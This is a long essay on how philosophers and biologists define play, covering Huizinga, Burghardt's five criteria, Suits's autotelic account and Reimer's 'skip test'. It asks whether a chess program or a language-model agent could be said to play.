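# Play as activity done for its own sake, and whether AI behaviour could count as play

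## What counts as play, and why the definition is disputed

Play is usually defined as activity that a person or an animal does for its own sake, unlike work, which serves some further end. Historians, philosophers, psychologists and biologists have studied it for more than a century without agreeing on a definition. In *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, the psychologist Gordon Burghardt (2010) divides animal play into three main forms: leaping, twisting and running about; carrying, biting and shaking objects; and social play such as chasing and wrestling. Humans also pretend, build and joke, among other things. Whether a machine could play is a newer question, and the answer depends heavily on the definition used.

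A kitten bats a ball across the floor, pounces on it, lets it go and bats it again. A chess program plays millions of practice games against itself. Both repeat the moves of a serious activity, hunting or beating an opponent, with variations and with no prey or rival present. Most people would readily call the kitten playful but hesitate over the program, even though "plays" is the ordinary verb for what it does with chess. The obvious reason to hesitate is that engineers run the practice games to make the program stronger, so the games are a means to an end. But biologists have long made a similar claim about the kitten, that batting balls trains it to catch mice. If they are right and practice can't count as play, the kitten isn't playing either.

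### Playing, and playing something

The English word "play" causes some of the confusion. In *#2. What Exactly Is Play?*, Peter Gray acknowledges that the word has various meanings but thinks this is a poor excuse for not studying play, because researchers need only make clear which category of activity they mean. The category here is what people mean by "just playing".

Someone can play a game without playing in the sense that matters here. In *The Nature of Play*, the sociologist Thomas Henricks (2008) explains that a game is in one sense a cultural format, a set of rules and customs within which people can interact. A professional footballer who has come to hate the sport and turns up for the salary still plays football. A chess program also plays chess in this thin sense, since its moves follow the rules. Similarly, a pianist "plays" at a wedding whether she is enjoying herself or only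 waiting to be paid. People can also play without a game, as a child does when rolling down a hill.

Leisure is too broad a definition of play because it includes napping and lying on a beach. Mere movement is even broader, since it includes a kitten jumping when a door slams. The kitten gets nothing out of the jump, but it is reacting to the noise rather than taking up an activity.

Being paid for an activity doesn't settle whether it is play, either. In *UT professor defines play, discovers even turtles need recess* (2010), a news item from the University of Tennessee, Burghardt remarks that for the luckiest people work is play. Henricks lists snowball fights, sandcastles and betting as things most people would call play, then shows how quickly each can stop being play, as when someone packs the snowballs with rocks, a bossy older child takes over the castle, or the gambler becomes desperate.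 A list of playful activities therefore cannot serve as a definition, because an activity can stop being play while it is still going on.

### Two definitions made for human culture

The best-known attempt to say what the items have in common is *Homo Ludens* (1938), by the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga. He began with the biological theories of his day, which explained play as a discharge of surplus energy, an instinct to imitate, a need for relaxation or training for adult life. He observed that their proponents generally took play's usefulness for granted. His own most concise definition, quoted in the essay *Homo Ludens: A Renewed Reading*, instead describes play as a voluntary activity with "its aim in itself". It keeps within fixed limits of time and place, follows rules that the players accept freely and then treat as binding, and comes with tension, joy and an awareness that it differs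 from ordinary life. A longer version, which Labaree (2021) reproduces in *Johan Huizinga on the Centrality of Play*, adds that nobody can profit from play.

The French writer Roger Caillois responded with a list of six features: play is free, separate from the rest of life, uncertain in its outcome, unproductive, governed by rules, and make-believe. Juul sets this list beside Huizinga's in *The Game, the Player, the World*. By "unproductive" Caillois meant, in *Man, Play and Games*, that play does not create goods, wealth or anything else new. Property may change hands among the players, so gambling still qualifies.

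These definitions give odd results for the two opening cases. The kitten follows no rules that anyone could state, and nobody knows whether it is aware of a difference from ordinary life. The chess program largely meets the criteria of rules, separateness and uncertainty. It fails the requirement that play be unproductive, because the process produces a stronger chess player, and it is hard to say what "freely accepted" would mean for it. These results are unsurprising, since Huizinga was not trying to classify kittens or software. Henricks notes that he cared mostly about contests between adults in European history and had little interest in solitary play.

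### Burghardt's five criteria

For a long time, students of animal behaviour had no definition of play that they could apply to animals, which follow no explicit rules and can't be questioned about what they are doing. Burghardt found that the definitions in the literature were vague, read human feelings into animals, or covered only certain categories of play. People recognised play in dogs and monkeys because the animals seemed to feel as people do when they play, but this was little help with fish or turtles. The problem became pressing for him at the National Zoo in Washington, where he watched a Nile softshell turtle named Pigface bat a basketball around. He had studied young reptiles for years without seeing anything he thought was play.

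His answer was a set of five criteria:

1. Incomplete function. The behaviour does not fully achieve what it normally would in the form or setting in which it occurs. Some of its elements, or the things it is directed at, contribute nothing to current survival.
2. Voluntary or autotelic. At least one of these words fits the behaviour: spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding, reinforcing, autotelic ("autotelic" means done for its own sake).
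3. Modified form. The behaviour differs from the serious version in structure or timing. It may be incomplete, usually because the animal holds back or drops the final steps; it may be exaggerated, awkward or precocious, meaning early for the animal's age; or the animal may change the form, the order or the target.
4. Repeated but not stereotyped. The animal performs the behaviour again and again in a similar form, without rigid sameness, during at least part of its development.
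5. Relaxed context. The animal begins when it has enough food, is healthy, and is free of serious stress and of strong competing urges to forage, mate or escape. Mild stress, boredom included, may actually encourage play.

A behaviour has to meet all five criteria before an observer can confidently call it play, but it only has to meet each one "in at least one respect". For example, an exaggerated movement meets the criterion on form even if its order and target are normal. The Peabody Essex Museum's *The (Neuro)science Behind Play* illustrates the criteria with a young child who sometimes eats with a spoon and sometimes plays with it. Suppose she bangs the spoon on the table after lunch. This meets all five criteria if no food reaches her mouth, nobody made her do it, the swings are bigger than eating requires, she keeps banging with changes of rhythm, and she is neither hungry nor frightened.

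The second criterion rules out almost nothing except reflexes and behaviour under compulsion, because behaviour has to meet only one of its seven alternatives, and "done for its own sake" is just one of them. A hungry dog that trots to its bowl meets the criterion, since it acts voluntarily, intentionally and with a reward in view. The other criteria exclude the dog's dinner from play, because eating is fully functional, has its normal form and comes from hunger.

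Burghardt made his criteria broad because pleasure, fun and excitement are hard to establish in animals unlike us. He left them out of his one-sentence summary, which refers only to behaviour "initiated voluntarily". A behaviour can therefore meet all five criteria without anyone having shown that the animal does it for its own sake. Burghardt counts gourmet cooking, doodling and an infant's learning to walk as play. Walking is a very useful skill, but later usefulness does not disqualify a behaviour, because the criteria concern what it achieves at the time.

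### The player's reason and the observer's record

The dispute comes from two ways of defining play. Philosophers tend to define it by the player's reason for doing it. Bernard Suits, for instance, held that play must be autotelic, or done for its own sake. By this definition, two people can make identical movements while one is playing and the other is working. Ethologists, the biologists who study behaviour in natural conditions, tend to define play by what an observer can record. Henricks notes that researchers who study people can ask them how they feel about what they are doing, while those who study animals must judge from outward manner alone.

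Ethologists also disagree about how to define play. Robert Fagen, who wrote a standard work on animal play in 1981, defined it by its function, as behaviour that develops, practises or maintains abilities and social relationships. Burghardt's criteria describe how the behaviour looks and when it happens. In *Playing it cool*, Wright, Mayhew and colleagues (2018) used both to score 283 bouts of play among young Tibetan macaques, while conceding that the ultimate benefits of play remain controversial. This is a problem for Fagen's definition, because observers can't identify play by its function if nobody is sure what that function is. The Psychonomic Society's *The Engine of Play* describes it as a paradox that evolutionary biologists, who study the function of behaviour, define play as having no obvious function. According to Held and Špinka (2011), researchers fall back on lists of criteria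 when no definition by function or structure is widely accepted.

A cruder test is whether observers agree that a behaviour is play. In an article hosted by Faunalytics (2015), the behavioural biologist Edwin van Leeuwen defends this test for animals like chimpanzees, whose chasing and wrestling look just like children's. "There is some value to our intuition," he says, but he wants stricter criteria for more distant species. Software that writes fluent English should also face stricter criteria, probably even more than a distant species such as a turtle. It learned from human writing, so its resemblance to a playful person is weak evidence about what produces the words.

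What do observers go by when they recognise play in children? Peter Smith and Ralph Vollstedt tested this in 1985, in a study that Jenvey and Jenvey (2002) describe in *Criteria Used to Categorize Children's Play*. They showed video excerpts of three- and four-year-olds at preschool to people with experience of observing children's play, such as trainee teachers, and to people without it. The participants judged whether each excerpt was play and also rated it on five criteria from earlier research:

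- flexibility, or variation in what the child does;
- positive affect, meaning signs of enjoyment;
- nonliterality, or pretending and "not really" doing the thing;
- intrinsic motivation, meaning that the drive to do it comes from the child;
- means over ends, meaning that the child cares more about the doing than about the result.

Four of the five criteria separated play from nonplay; the exception was intrinsic motivation. The more criteria people saw in an excerpt, the more consistently they called it play.

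This is a problem for the view that being done for its own sake is essential to play, because intrinsic motivation seems to be psychologists' term for the same idea. A careful reader might not give it much weight, though, since there are at least two explanations compatible with that view.

Motivation is hard to see on a video. And in a preschool, where children mostly choose what to do, nearly everything they do may be intrinsically motivated, in which case the criterion cannot distinguish play from other activity. Observers could, however, use the means-over-ends criterion, which is closely related to "for its own sake". So people do seem to notice whether a child cares about the result, at least when the question is put that way.

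Jenvey and Jenvey then asked what people would say without a list in front of them. Six school psychology students and six primary teachers watched eight clips of older children and wrote down why each was play. They mentioned signs of enjoyment 36 times, toys and props 35 times, and communication between the children 33 times. They mentioned lack of restraint, which the researchers liken to means over ends, 17 times, and pretending 13 times. The study is small. A more serious limit here is that experienced researchers had already judged all eight clips to be play, so the study shows what people notice in play but not what they would use to tell play from something else.

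### Doubts about any single definition

Brian Sutton-Smith, who wrote or edited some fifty books on play and games, recalled in *Play Theory* (2008) that over sixty-five years he had repeatedly thought he had found the meaning of play, only for other questions to arise. He concluded that "something about the nature of play itself frustrates fixed meaning."

He argues in part that definitions reflect their authors' ideals. Henricks reports that Sutton-Smith sorted hundreds of studies into seven "rhetorics", or broad ways of talking about play, and that he and Diana Kelly-Byrne criticised scholars for idealising play. Researchers write about friendly snowball fights and overlook nasty ones. Sutton-Smith had met this tendency early, with his doctoral thesis on the games of New Zealand schoolchildren. The chairman of his committee objected because it included the rude jokes and rhymes the children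 whispered to one another. In 1953 Sutton-Smith learned that the thesis would fail unless he removed the rhymes.

Sutton-Smith's doubts are a strong objection to a single formula for everything from teasing to religious festivals, but a weaker one to a working test for whether a particular behaviour is play in the "just playing" sense. He seems to have left room for such a test. In his foreword to Burghardt's *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2006), he called play "a continuing bafflement" to scientists, then recommended the book as the map on which other scholars would have to place their own work. A test can be useful even if borderline cases remain unclear, provided that whoever applies it says which reading of each criterion they are using. This matters most for the second criterion, since "voluntary" and "done for its own sake" can lead to different verdicts on the same behaviour.

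### Motive, evolved function and some terms from AI

A kitten could bat a ball purely for the sake of batting it, even if its ancestors' play made them better hunters, because an animal's motive is distinct from the evolved function of its behaviour. The motive is what moves the animal to act now, while the evolved function is the past benefit that led natural selection to preserve the behaviour. People eat because they are hungry or because the food is good, without necessarily thinking about survival, although appetite was preserved because eating sustains life. "Autotelic" describes the motive, so a discovery about evolved function would not make the kitten's activity instrumental, that is, a means to an end outside it.

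The evidence for the practice theory is thin. The psychologist Karl Groos proposed in the 1890s that young animals play to perfect the instincts they will need as adults, and his view dominated for decades. Yet the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a 1980 study by Tim Caro in which kittens raised without toys grew up to hunt as successfully as kittens raised with them. How much young meerkats play does not predict their later hunting success either. Other proposals are that play helps animals learn about their surroundings in the moment, that it advertises good health, or that it is a by-product of behaviour useful for other reasons. Researchers currently know more about the motive for play than about its function. The encyclopedia's entry treats it as clear that play is rewarding, but treats the question of what play is for as unsettled.

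The distinction is harder to draw for the chess program, and it helps to know how reinforcement learning works. In this kind of training, a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers decide what earns the reward; in chess it might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. When biologists call play "rewarding", they mean that the animal finds something in it that makes it want to continue. The reward in reinforcement learning is a number used in a calculation, and whether anything in the system corresponds to wanting is a separate question. Burghardt's second criterion includes both "rewarding" and "reinforcing", so a careless reader could conclude that almost any such system meets it just because the words match.

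During training, the reward shapes the AI system. Once people put the system to use, its settings usually stay fixed, and often nobody computes a reward. The system may still do what earned reward earlier, loosely as an animal still does what benefited its ancestors. The reward that shaped a trained system therefore does not directly reveal the system's present aim, if it has one.

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further, in part by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and solve problems. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. An agent can search the web, edit files or move a character around a simulated world for hours. Usually a person supplies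 the task, so the agent's activity has an obvious purpose outside itself and is easy to call work. When nobody supplies a task, the judgement about whether the activity counts as play has to rest on what the agent does and why.

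## Is the activity done for its own sake?

An activity is autotelic if it is done for its own sake. Suppose a woman buys flour to bake a cake. She may be baking because guests are coming, but if she simply wants to bake, she has no further reason and her baking is autotelic. The philosopher Bernard Suits built his definition of play on this idea. Much of the later argument is about the obvious reply that people play because it's fun.

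### Suits on playing and on playing games

Suits's "Words on Play" (1977) sets two conditions for play. The activity must be autotelic, meaning done for its own sake, and the player must temporarily divert to it resources that mainly serve instrumental purposes. A clerk who folds invoice paper into aeroplanes just for the sake of folding them meets both conditions. The second condition matters because Suits did not count every autotelic activity as play. According to Yorke's *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (2019), his counterexample was Aristotle contemplating the Unmoved Mover, an autotelic but serious activity.

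Critics, among whom Yorke lists Richard Royce, have argued that Suits's second condition is both too broad and too narrow. It lets in someone who takes an afternoon off work to look at paintings, who has diverted time to an autotelic activity but may not be playing. It also requires the diversion to be temporary, which excludes a woman who sells her business and spends the rest of her life sailing for the love of it. Small children fit the condition poorly too, since nobody has committed a toddler's afternoon to anything. These objections seem right to methodical readers of Suits, but his first condition can stand without the second.

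Suits defined playing a game separately, and saw no logical connection between the two. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) gives the definition, which Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, explain with the example of golf. It has three elements:

- The prelusory goal is a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole.
- The constitutive rules forbid the most efficient way of bringing it about, such as carrying the ball down the fairway and dropping it in.
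- The lusory attitude is the player's willing acceptance of those rules because they make the game possible.

Suits's own short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." His requirement of a lusory attitude excludes people who use inefficient means because they have no choice. Hurka and Tasioulas give the example of a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. He would use the machine if he had one, so he isn't playing a game.

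The lusory attitude is different from doing something for its own sake, though the two are easy to confuse. Hurka and Tasioulas imagine a "pure professional" golfer who cares only about money. He has to play golf to earn it, so he accepts the rules in order to play, which is enough for the lusory attitude. But he isn't "just playing". Evidence that an agent accepts a game's rules therefore doesn't show why it wants to play.

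### Is fun a further end?

Stephen Schmid, a philosopher of sport, criticised the autotelic definition of play in papers published in 2009 and 2011. If someone plays tennis because it is fun, then fun looks like a purpose beyond the tennis, and the tennis like a means to it. The same goes for playing because it is challenging or interesting. Since people nearly always have some such reason, almost nothing they do would be purely autotelic. According to Klein in *The Value of Play and the Good Human Life*, Schmid concludes that Suits's definition leaves genuine play an empty concept.

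Schmid also thought that writers on sport used "autotelic" in three senses. Sometimes they meant that the activity itself has some property that makes it an end. He rejected this because nobody could say what the property was, and because throwing a baseball may be an end on one occasion and a means on another. Sometimes they meant that the agent values the activity for itself. He found this either circular or a disguised way of valuing a state of mind, such as enjoyment. Sometimes they meant that the agent acts for intrinsic reasons. Schmid kept this idea but dropped the word "autotelic". In his view, play is activity that people take up for intrinsic reasons such as fun, which he tied to basic human needs for satisfaction, well-being and autonomy. He thought that we should determine empirically which reasons are intrinsic, by looking at how they affect behaviour.

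Royce raised a similar objection to Suits, who had said that a person can play for amusement but not for self-improvement. If doing something for one's own good makes it instrumental, Royce asked, why doesn't doing it to amuse oneself?

Klein accepts much of Schmid's criticism but thinks the choice between autotelic and instrumental is a false one. He compares play to friendship, which people value both for itself and as part of a good life. In his view, play is a part of living well, not a cause of it, just as swinging a bat is a part of playing baseball. This may be right about the value of play, but it helps less in deciding whether a particular behaviour is play, because two people could both have play in their lives while only one of them is playing at a given moment.

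### Reimer's reply

Reimer (2024) gives the most detailed defence of Suits on this point in *Play as an Autotelic Activity*. He argues that Schmid was wrong to look for a special property in the activity. On his view, calling something an end in itself only describes its place in the agent's reasoning, as the point where that reasoning stops. An agent may have nothing to add beyond "I just want to do it." In a story Suits had told, a Roman named Gluteus Maximus contemplates God while barbarians attack the city. A sergeant suggests one further purpose after another for doing so, and Gluteus rejects them all.

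Reimer also separates a game from each player's part in it. One person can play a match for its own sake while her opponent plays it for money, so the match as a joint event is neither autotelic nor instrumental. But each player's own activity on that occasion is one or the other, depending on her intention.

A more serious difficulty is that every move in a game serves a purpose, so it is hard to see how the game can be played for its own sake. A chess player, for example, gives up a knight to open a line, and opens the line to attack the king. Reimer answers by distinguishing the whole activity from its parts. He borrows the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's term "orthotelic" for an activity that is autotelic (done for its own sake) as a whole but whose parts are means to an end inside it.

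His main example is baking a cake. The baker breaks the eggs to make the batter and mixes the batter so that it can go in the tin. Every step serves the internal end of having a baked cake. If she is baking for a birthday party, the whole activity also serves an external end, which makes it instrumental. But she may bake because she likes baking. She still follows the recipe and aims at a proper cake, and she may eat it or feed it to the dog afterwards, but the cake isn't why she baked. She doesn't want to prolong the mixing, which isn't an end in itself, or to skip it, because she wants to go through the whole process.

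Winning is the goal in a game, as a finished cake is the goal in baking. A player can try hard to win without that being her reason for playing. If she enters for the prize money, however, both playing and winning become means to something outside the game. Reimer suggests that defeat shows the difference. If she came only for the money, losing makes the whole effort a failure, but if she came to play, she may be disappointed and still think the game was worth playing.

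Some play has no internal end. Reimer mentions Suits's example of Johnny, a boy playing with his mashed potatoes. Johnny drops some on his plate to see whether it splashes in a funny way or annoys his parents, then tries something else. The splash isn't meant to complete any plan. This sort of play is autotelic without being orthotelic, and it probably resembles a kitten's play with a ball more than chess does.

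That leaves fun. Reimer concedes that people sometimes use an activity merely as a means to a feeling. Someone who takes the drug MDMA for the euphoria would gladly have the euphoria without swallowing pills. But he denies that the pleasure of a good game of basketball is like this. He relies on Candace Vogler, a philosopher of action, who distinguishes between acting from pleasure and acting to produce a pleasant feeling. The pleasure she has in mind is absorption in what one is doing, so it requires something to be absorbed in, whereas a drug could produce a pleasant feeling instantly without such absorption. Gilbert Ryle had made the same point about a man who enjoys digging: "His digging was his pleasure, and not a vehicle of his pleasure."

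Reimer adds that a basketball player who treated each pass as a way to give himself pleasure would probably not enjoy the game. The pleasure comes when he pays attention to the game and tries to win. Similarly, Reimer argues that someone who wants a challenge can satisfy that wish only by concentrating on a difficult task.

I find this convincing for absorbing activities, but less so for thrills. Reimer treats riding a roller coaster for the thrill like taking the drug, as a means to a feeling. But most people would say that a child who rolls down a hill to get dizzy is playing, and Caillois made such games of sensation one of his four types of play. Reimer could reply that the child wants to get dizzy by rolling and would turn down a dizziness pill. If so, the rolling isn't merely a means, but the same may be true of the ride for many people on roller coasters. Reimer (2025), a conference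 abstract with the same title as the article, makes the more modest claim that at least some activities can be done both from pleasure and for their own sake. That claim is enough to answer Schmid's charge that the definition leaves nothing to count as play.

### The skip test

Reimer's examples rely on one thought. If the baker only wants a cake for the party, she would skip the baking if she could. If she wants to bake, the offer of a finished cake gives her no reason to stop. This suggests a test that does not depend on settling what pleasure is:

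1. Pick out the activity as a whole. A chess player who would happily win in two moves instead of five is not trying to skip the game.
2. List the results outside the activity that the agent might want from it.
3. Give the agent those results in advance, with no conditions, and make sure it knows that it has them.
4. See whether it does the activity anyway.

Suppose three people come to a club for an evening of chess with a £200 prize. Marta needs the money for a bill, Tom plays because a long game takes his mind off work and helps him sleep, and Ines likes playing chess. If the organiser gave Marta £200 before the first round and told her she was free to leave, she would leave. Tom would have stayed at home if he had been sleeping well anyway. For both of them, chess is a means to something else. Only Ines passes the skip test, because she would still want to play if she already had the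 £200 and a good night's sleep.

If Vogler and Reimer are right, the organiser can't give Ines the enjoyment without the chess, because the enjoyment she is after consists in being absorbed in the game. A pill could give her a pleasant evening, but it would be a different pleasure.

Passing the test only rules out the ends that somebody thought to list. Ines may stay to impress another member of the club rather than for the chess. Failing isn't quite conclusive either, since she might go home with the £200 because she was tired. The organiser would need to know what she does on comparable evenings when there is no prize.

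Not everything that passes the skip test is play. A man who visits his wife's grave every Sunday may have no further purpose, and someone with a compulsion to wash his hands may carry on after being assured that they are clean, but nobody would call either of these play. Reimer says he is not offering a full definition that separates play from other autotelic activities. The skip test covers only one condition of play, so a behaviour that passes it still has to look like play in other respects.

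### Mixed and changing motives

People can do something for more than one reason. A poker player may want both the money and the game. If she has to choose between £200 and an evening of poker, she may take the £200 because her rent is due, and that choice would wrongly suggest that she doesn't care about the game. This is why she gets the money first in the third step. If she then plays for matchsticks, she is playing poker at least partly for its own sake.

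In a harder case, she is tired after work, and neither the money nor the pleasure of the game alone would get her out of the house, but the two together do. She fails the test, because she would stay at home if she already had the money. Yet the game was part of her reason for going, so it seems too harsh to say that she was only working. I doubt there is a yes-or-no answer. It is more accurate to say how much of the activity would remain without each of the other reasons.

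Professionals who love their sport are a common case of mixed motives. Suits requires play to divert resources from instrumental use, which makes it hard to count them as playing, since their training hours are already committed to earning a living. The skip test is easier for them to pass. A footballer who received all her future wages today might stop training, but she would pass if she kept going. Ryall (2021) argues in *Playing sport playfully* that a playful attitude has a place even in elite and professional sport, so at least some professionals may pass the test.

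Motives can also change during an activity. *The opacity of play* (Nguyen, 2021) discusses an example from the philosopher Adrian Currie. In a party game called Bag On Your Head, everyone wears a paper bag and stumbles about trying to pull off other people's bags. The last person with a bag on wins, and the best part is watching how long they take to notice. After one very funny round, a rich guest who dislikes the silliness promises the winner of the next round a collection of Fabergé eggs. The players become serious and stop having fun, although the rules haven't changed.

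The first round was play, but the second probably wasn't for most of the participants, so a single verdict on the evening would be wrong. The reverse also happens, as when someone starts running on a doctor's orders and after a few months would run anyway. The skip test therefore applies to an agent over a particular period, and a result from last month may no longer hold.

### Wanting to win for the sake of the struggle

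A player who cares only about winning causes a different problem for the test. The organiser can give her a trophy without a game, but he can't give her a win because, as Suits thought, one can't really win a game without playing it. So she will refuse to skip the game, even if she finds every minute of it tedious.

Nguyen's *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019) distinguishes achievement play from striving play. An achievement player wants to win, either for its own sake or for what follows from winning, while a striving player takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. People ordinarily choose means because they want an end, but a striving player adopts an end because of the means it will force her to use. For example, nobody needs a ball to go through a hoop, but people have to want it to for the length of a game in order to play basketball.

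Nguyen argues that striving play exists with a story about playing racquetball with his wife for their health and enjoyment. Suppose they are evenly matched and a professional offers free lessons to him alone. If he wanted above all to win, he should accept. But it would make sense to refuse, even though he plays wholeheartedly to win, because lessons would spoil the balance that makes their games exciting. He also points to what he calls stupid games, such as Bag On Your Head and Twister, which are fun only if people try to win and are most fun when they fail.

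Nguyen describes the goal that a striving player adopts as a disposable end, one she can drop afterwards without much damage to what she values in the long run. In a commentary on his work, Camp points out that people regularly take up hobbies such as knitting or kickboxing for health or company. She reads Nguyen as thinking that a more distinctive feature of striving play is that the player often has to do more than turn her attention away from the larger purpose.

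Striving play, however, is not the same as playing for its own sake. Nguyen says his distinction doesn't match the one between intrinsic and extrinsic value. A person can strive in a marathon for the sake of her health. At the chess club, Tom is a striving player because he needs the struggle to take his mind off work, but he fails the skip test. Ines is also a striving player, and she passes. Marta is an achievement player who wants what winning brings. The woman who wants only to win is an achievement player with no further end. The skip test works badly in her case, and Reimer's question about defeat works better, because a lost game was a wasted evening for this woman.

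Nguyen's account also explains why watching a game may reveal little about why someone is playing. Some goals are self-effacing, meaning that a person can't reach them while thinking about them. Tom won't relax if he checks every few minutes whether he is relaxed. He has to put his reason out of mind and become absorbed in winning. Stephanie Patridge, another philosopher to whom Nguyen replies, concluded that a fully absorbed striving player and an achievement player should behave identically inside the game. Nguyen agrees, though he thinks that many everyday players keep their larger purpose partly in mind. For example, his critic William Morgan gives racquetball opponents the benefit of the doubt on close calls because he wants a friendly game. Nguyen will ignore a beginner's disastrous opening mistake at a board game so that the beginner can enjoy the rest.

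### Evidence from an agent that cannot vouch for itself

A kitten can't report its motives, and a language model trained on human writing can claim to do something for its own sake whether or not that is true. We therefore have to judge the motives of such agents mainly by their behaviour.

Suits gave an example of how this could work in a 1970 paper, which Yorke summarises. J. B. Lovegold, a businessman, realises that for over a year he has been keeping a weaker competitor in business just so that he can go on competing with him, even though it has cost him money. He concludes that he has been playing a game without knowing it. If asked earlier, he would presumably have said that he was trying to make a profit, but his accounts would have been better evidence of his motive than his answer. An outsider with the accounts could have reached the same conclusion after ruling out other explanations,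 such as a fear of being investigated as a monopoly.

For Suits's and Reimer's idea of play, the relevant evidence is whether an agent continues an activity once it already has the results it might have wanted. It must actually have those results, since asking a language model to imagine having them only produces more text. It must also be able to stop and have something else it could do. Even then, a trained system may continue simply because the activity once earned it reward, much as a compulsive hand-washer keeps washing hands that are already clean, so continuing would not prove that it was playing.

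The lusory attitude calls for different evidence, because an agent can keep to the rules without accepting them. If a chess program's software offers it only legal moves, the program has no opportunity to cheat and so nothing to accept. An observer would have to give the agent a shortcut that it can recognise and use, then see whether it declines. Suits's categories, as Mitchell presents them in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, help interpret the result. A cheat cares about the goal but not the rules, a trifler keeps the rules but doesn't care about the goal, and a player cares about both. But an agent trained to obey rules may decline the shortcut out of obedience, and the pure professional golfer would decline it for the money.

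Schmid's account is the hardest to apply to a machine because he explains intrinsic reasons by human psychological needs. An observer would first have to show that the system has such needs, or something with the same function. His suggestion that we can detect reasons through their effects on behaviour is still useful. Reimer's account is less demanding here because he doesn't make pleasure part of what it means for an activity to be an end in itself, but it does require an agent that acts with intentions.

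Evidence of striving play comes mostly from outside the game. Patridge describes a professional athlete who quits a sport while still winning because she no longer enjoys it. Nguyen concludes that she was a striving player, since someone who cared only about winning would have no reason to quit. Her decision shows that winning wasn't enough for her, but not that she would ever have played unpaid. For an artificial agent, the comparable choices would be when to start, when to stop and whom to play. An agent that prefers close contests to easy wins looks like a striving player, but if it is still learning, it might choose them because they teach it more. The preference would be better evidence if it continued after the agent's settings were fixed and practice could no longer benefit it.

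## Does the behaviour look like play? Function, form and repetition

Visiting a grave can pass the skip test, but it isn't play, partly because it doesn't look like play. Three of Burghardt's criteria describe what play looks like: incomplete function, modified form and varied repetition. An observer can check all three without knowing the motive. They are easiest to check in that order, because she has to know what a behaviour normally achieves before she can compare it with the serious version, and she has to see it several times before she can judge how it repeats.

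### Incomplete does not mean useless

A chase normally gets a cat a meal, but a kitten that catches a ball has nothing to eat, so its chase is not fully functional.

Writers often shorten this criterion to "no function". *Play in Elephants*, for example, lists "lack of functionality" in its working definition. This is stricter, since it would exclude any play that turned out to have a function. Burghardt's one-sentence definition, which *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* adopts for a study of orangutans, avoids this problem by requiring only that the behaviour be "seemingly non-functional".

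Most biologists expect play to have some benefit. It takes time and energy and makes an animal easier for predators to catch, so natural selection should otherwise have removed it. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* sets out this reasoning and some possible benefits, such as the development of muscle fibres and of connections in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. These benefits would mostly come after the play ends, so the criterion allows them.

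Adult chimpanzees fish for termites by pushing a stripped, moistened stick into a mound and eating the termites that cling to it. Young chimpanzees strip leaves from twigs and poke them into holes long before they catch anything. In *Play*, a collection of studies they edited, Bruner, Jolly and Sylva (1976) suggest that the young learn the separate parts of the skill this way. Stripping twigs yields no termites at the time, so it is incomplete in function even if it later helps the animal feed itself. The editors' evidence is a young chimpanzee named Merlin, who lost his mother in his third year and was still bad at termite fishing at four and a half. Lack of play may not be the only cause, though, since he also had no mother to watch.

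An experiment with children gives better evidence of a delayed benefit. Sylva, Bruner and Genova asked children aged three to five to get a prize out of a box beyond their reach, which they could do only by clamping two sticks together. Of the children who had played with the sticks and clamps beforehand, 39 per cent solved the problem without help, compared with 41 per cent of those who had watched the whole solution, 20 per cent of those who had practised under instruction and 8 per cent of those with no preparation. The play didn't get the children a prize at the time, so it was incomplete in function, even though it seems to have helped them soon afterwards.

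Some benefits come during the play itself. A kitten gets warm while chasing a ball, and a child fiddling with a clamp may learn that it is stiff. These benefits don't make the behaviour fully functional, because the check compares a behaviour with its own normal result, and chasing isn't normally a way to get warm.

The main error in applying the check is to call a behaviour functionless because nobody has found its function. Many people would say a cat is playing when it bats a live rat about, leaps back and pounces again without killing it. *Are These Cats Playing?* (Gajdoš Kmecová, Pet'ková and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on cats, describes a long-standing alternative explanation, that the cat is hunting in earnest but is afraid of being bitten. On that view, the exaggerated leaps serve to keep the cat away from the rat's teeth. The review also notes that hunger makes cats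 more likely to behave this way with large prey, which would be odd if they were only playing. An observer could test the explanation by comparing how the same cat treats dangerous and harmless prey. If the leaps mostly disappear when the prey can't bite, they were probably protective.

The opposite error is to count a failed attempt as play. A fish that snaps at a spot of laser light gets no food, but it may still be hunting if it took the spot for food. Eisenbeiser, Serbe-Kamp and colleagues (2022), in *Gills Just Want to Have Fun*, shone laser pointers into aquariums, mostly in pet shops, and found that 58 of 66 species responded. They argue that the fish carried on even though they could soon tell that the spot was neither food nor a threat. They also concede that the fish might have been attacking or investigating it. Other researchers had watched anemonefish lunge at a laser spot without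 trying to bite it, and concluded that the fish were defending their territory. An observer therefore has to specify which serious function she wants to rule out, then look for evidence that the animal isn't still trying to achieve it.

### What changes when animals play-fight

Observers check form by comparing the behaviour with its serious version, and play fighting shows most of the usual differences. The animals exaggerate their movements, bounding where an animal in a real fight would advance directly. They leave sequences unfinished, ending a lunge with a harmless mouthing bite. They also mix up the order, as when an animal breaks off a winning attack and rolls onto its back.

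Play also changes how partners treat each other, in two ways that would usually be mistakes in a real fight. In role reversal, the animal on top ends up underneath, or the chaser becomes the chased. In self-handicapping, the stronger animal holds back or puts itself at a disadvantage, as an adult might play tennis left-handed against a child.

Cordoni, Pirarba and colleagues (2022), in *Adult–adult play in captive lowland gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, had to make these comparisons precise because they had filmed adult lowland gorillas playing together, which almost never happens. Only three of the 590 play sessions in a French zoo group were between two adults, the dominant male and a nursing female, and all three took place on one rainy afternoon. The female started each session by playfully biting or patting the male.

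The researchers defined playful and aggressive versions of the same acts. For example, a gorilla closes its mouth on its partner in both a play bite and an aggressive bite, but only the aggressive bite does harm. This definition works because an observer can usually see the difference. Other definitions rely on words such as "gently", so the observer comes close to judging whether the act looks like play. Two trained observers still agreed fairly well on how to classify the behaviour, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

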